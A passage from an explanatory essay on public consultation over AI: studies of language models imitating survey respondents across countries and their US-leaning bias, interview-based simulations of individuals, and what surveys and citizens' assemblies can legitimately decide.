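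Replacing people altogether with a model is much harder to defend. Some researchers have asked a model to answer as a Kenyan farmer or a Japanese student would. In 2023 Mohammad Atari and colleagues gave ChatGPT questions from the World Values Survey and compared its answers with those of people in 65 countries. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less the model's answers resembled those of people there, with a correlation of −0.70. Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic found the same year that a model's answers were closest to opinion in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking the questions in another language didn't reliably bring the answers closer to those of people who speak it.

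Telling a model which country to answer for helps somewhat. Yan Tao and colleagues found in 2024 that this brought newer models closer to the values of that country's people in 71% to 81% of cases, though Durmus and colleagues warned that such answers can rely on stereotypes. All of these studies tested models that are now at least two years old, and current ones may do better. But checking whether a model imitates Malawians accurately still requires asking Malawians, and such checks are hardest where few surveys exist.

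The best results come from models based on real interviews. Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each in 2024, then had a model predict their answers to a standard social survey. The model matched their answers 85% as accurately as the participants themselves did when they retook the survey two weeks later. Such a model might help researchers try out new questions between surveys. But it would not replace consent, since the person it imitates never agreed to the answer and may have changed her mind since the interview.

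### What these methods can decide

Surveys and assemblies can legitimately challenge what governments say on their people's behalf. If the Philippine delegation claimed that Filipinos cared only about attracting data centres, a good national survey could show that the claim was wrong. This requires only a sound sample and published questions, not new powers.

A fund that already has money could go further and hand particular decisions to the people it consults, such as which regions to serve first or whether to offer cash or services. It would need to promise in advance to follow their answer or explain publicly why it had not. The governments in Glasgow never made such a promise. A company could make one too, and would probably need to if it wanted people to take its consultations seriously. Polling by Anthropic found that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about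 how AI is developed and used.

Surveys and citizens' assemblies are less suited to deciding whether to tax people or limit their rights, because voters can remove a government that taxes them unfairly but not a survey sample or 100 people chosen by lottery. The philosopher Cristina Lafont adds that an assembly's members change their minds as they learn, so their conclusions may no longer match those of the public they were chosen to resemble. She thinks assemblies should inform public debate, and that other citizens should not have to defer to them. This objection is strongest when an assembly's decision would bind people who took no part in it.

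A worldwide majority also has a weak claim to settle questions that mainly concern one community. Even if most of humanity favoured Spanish-language tutors in a Kichwa-speaking town, that would be no reason to override the town. Lorna needs some protection from majorities too. The 64% who wanted to serve the poorest regions first give a fund a reason to begin in Malawi, but they weren't asked whether people who lose their jobs to AI should get nothing. About a third of respondents gave lost jobs as the reason for sharing AI's benefits.
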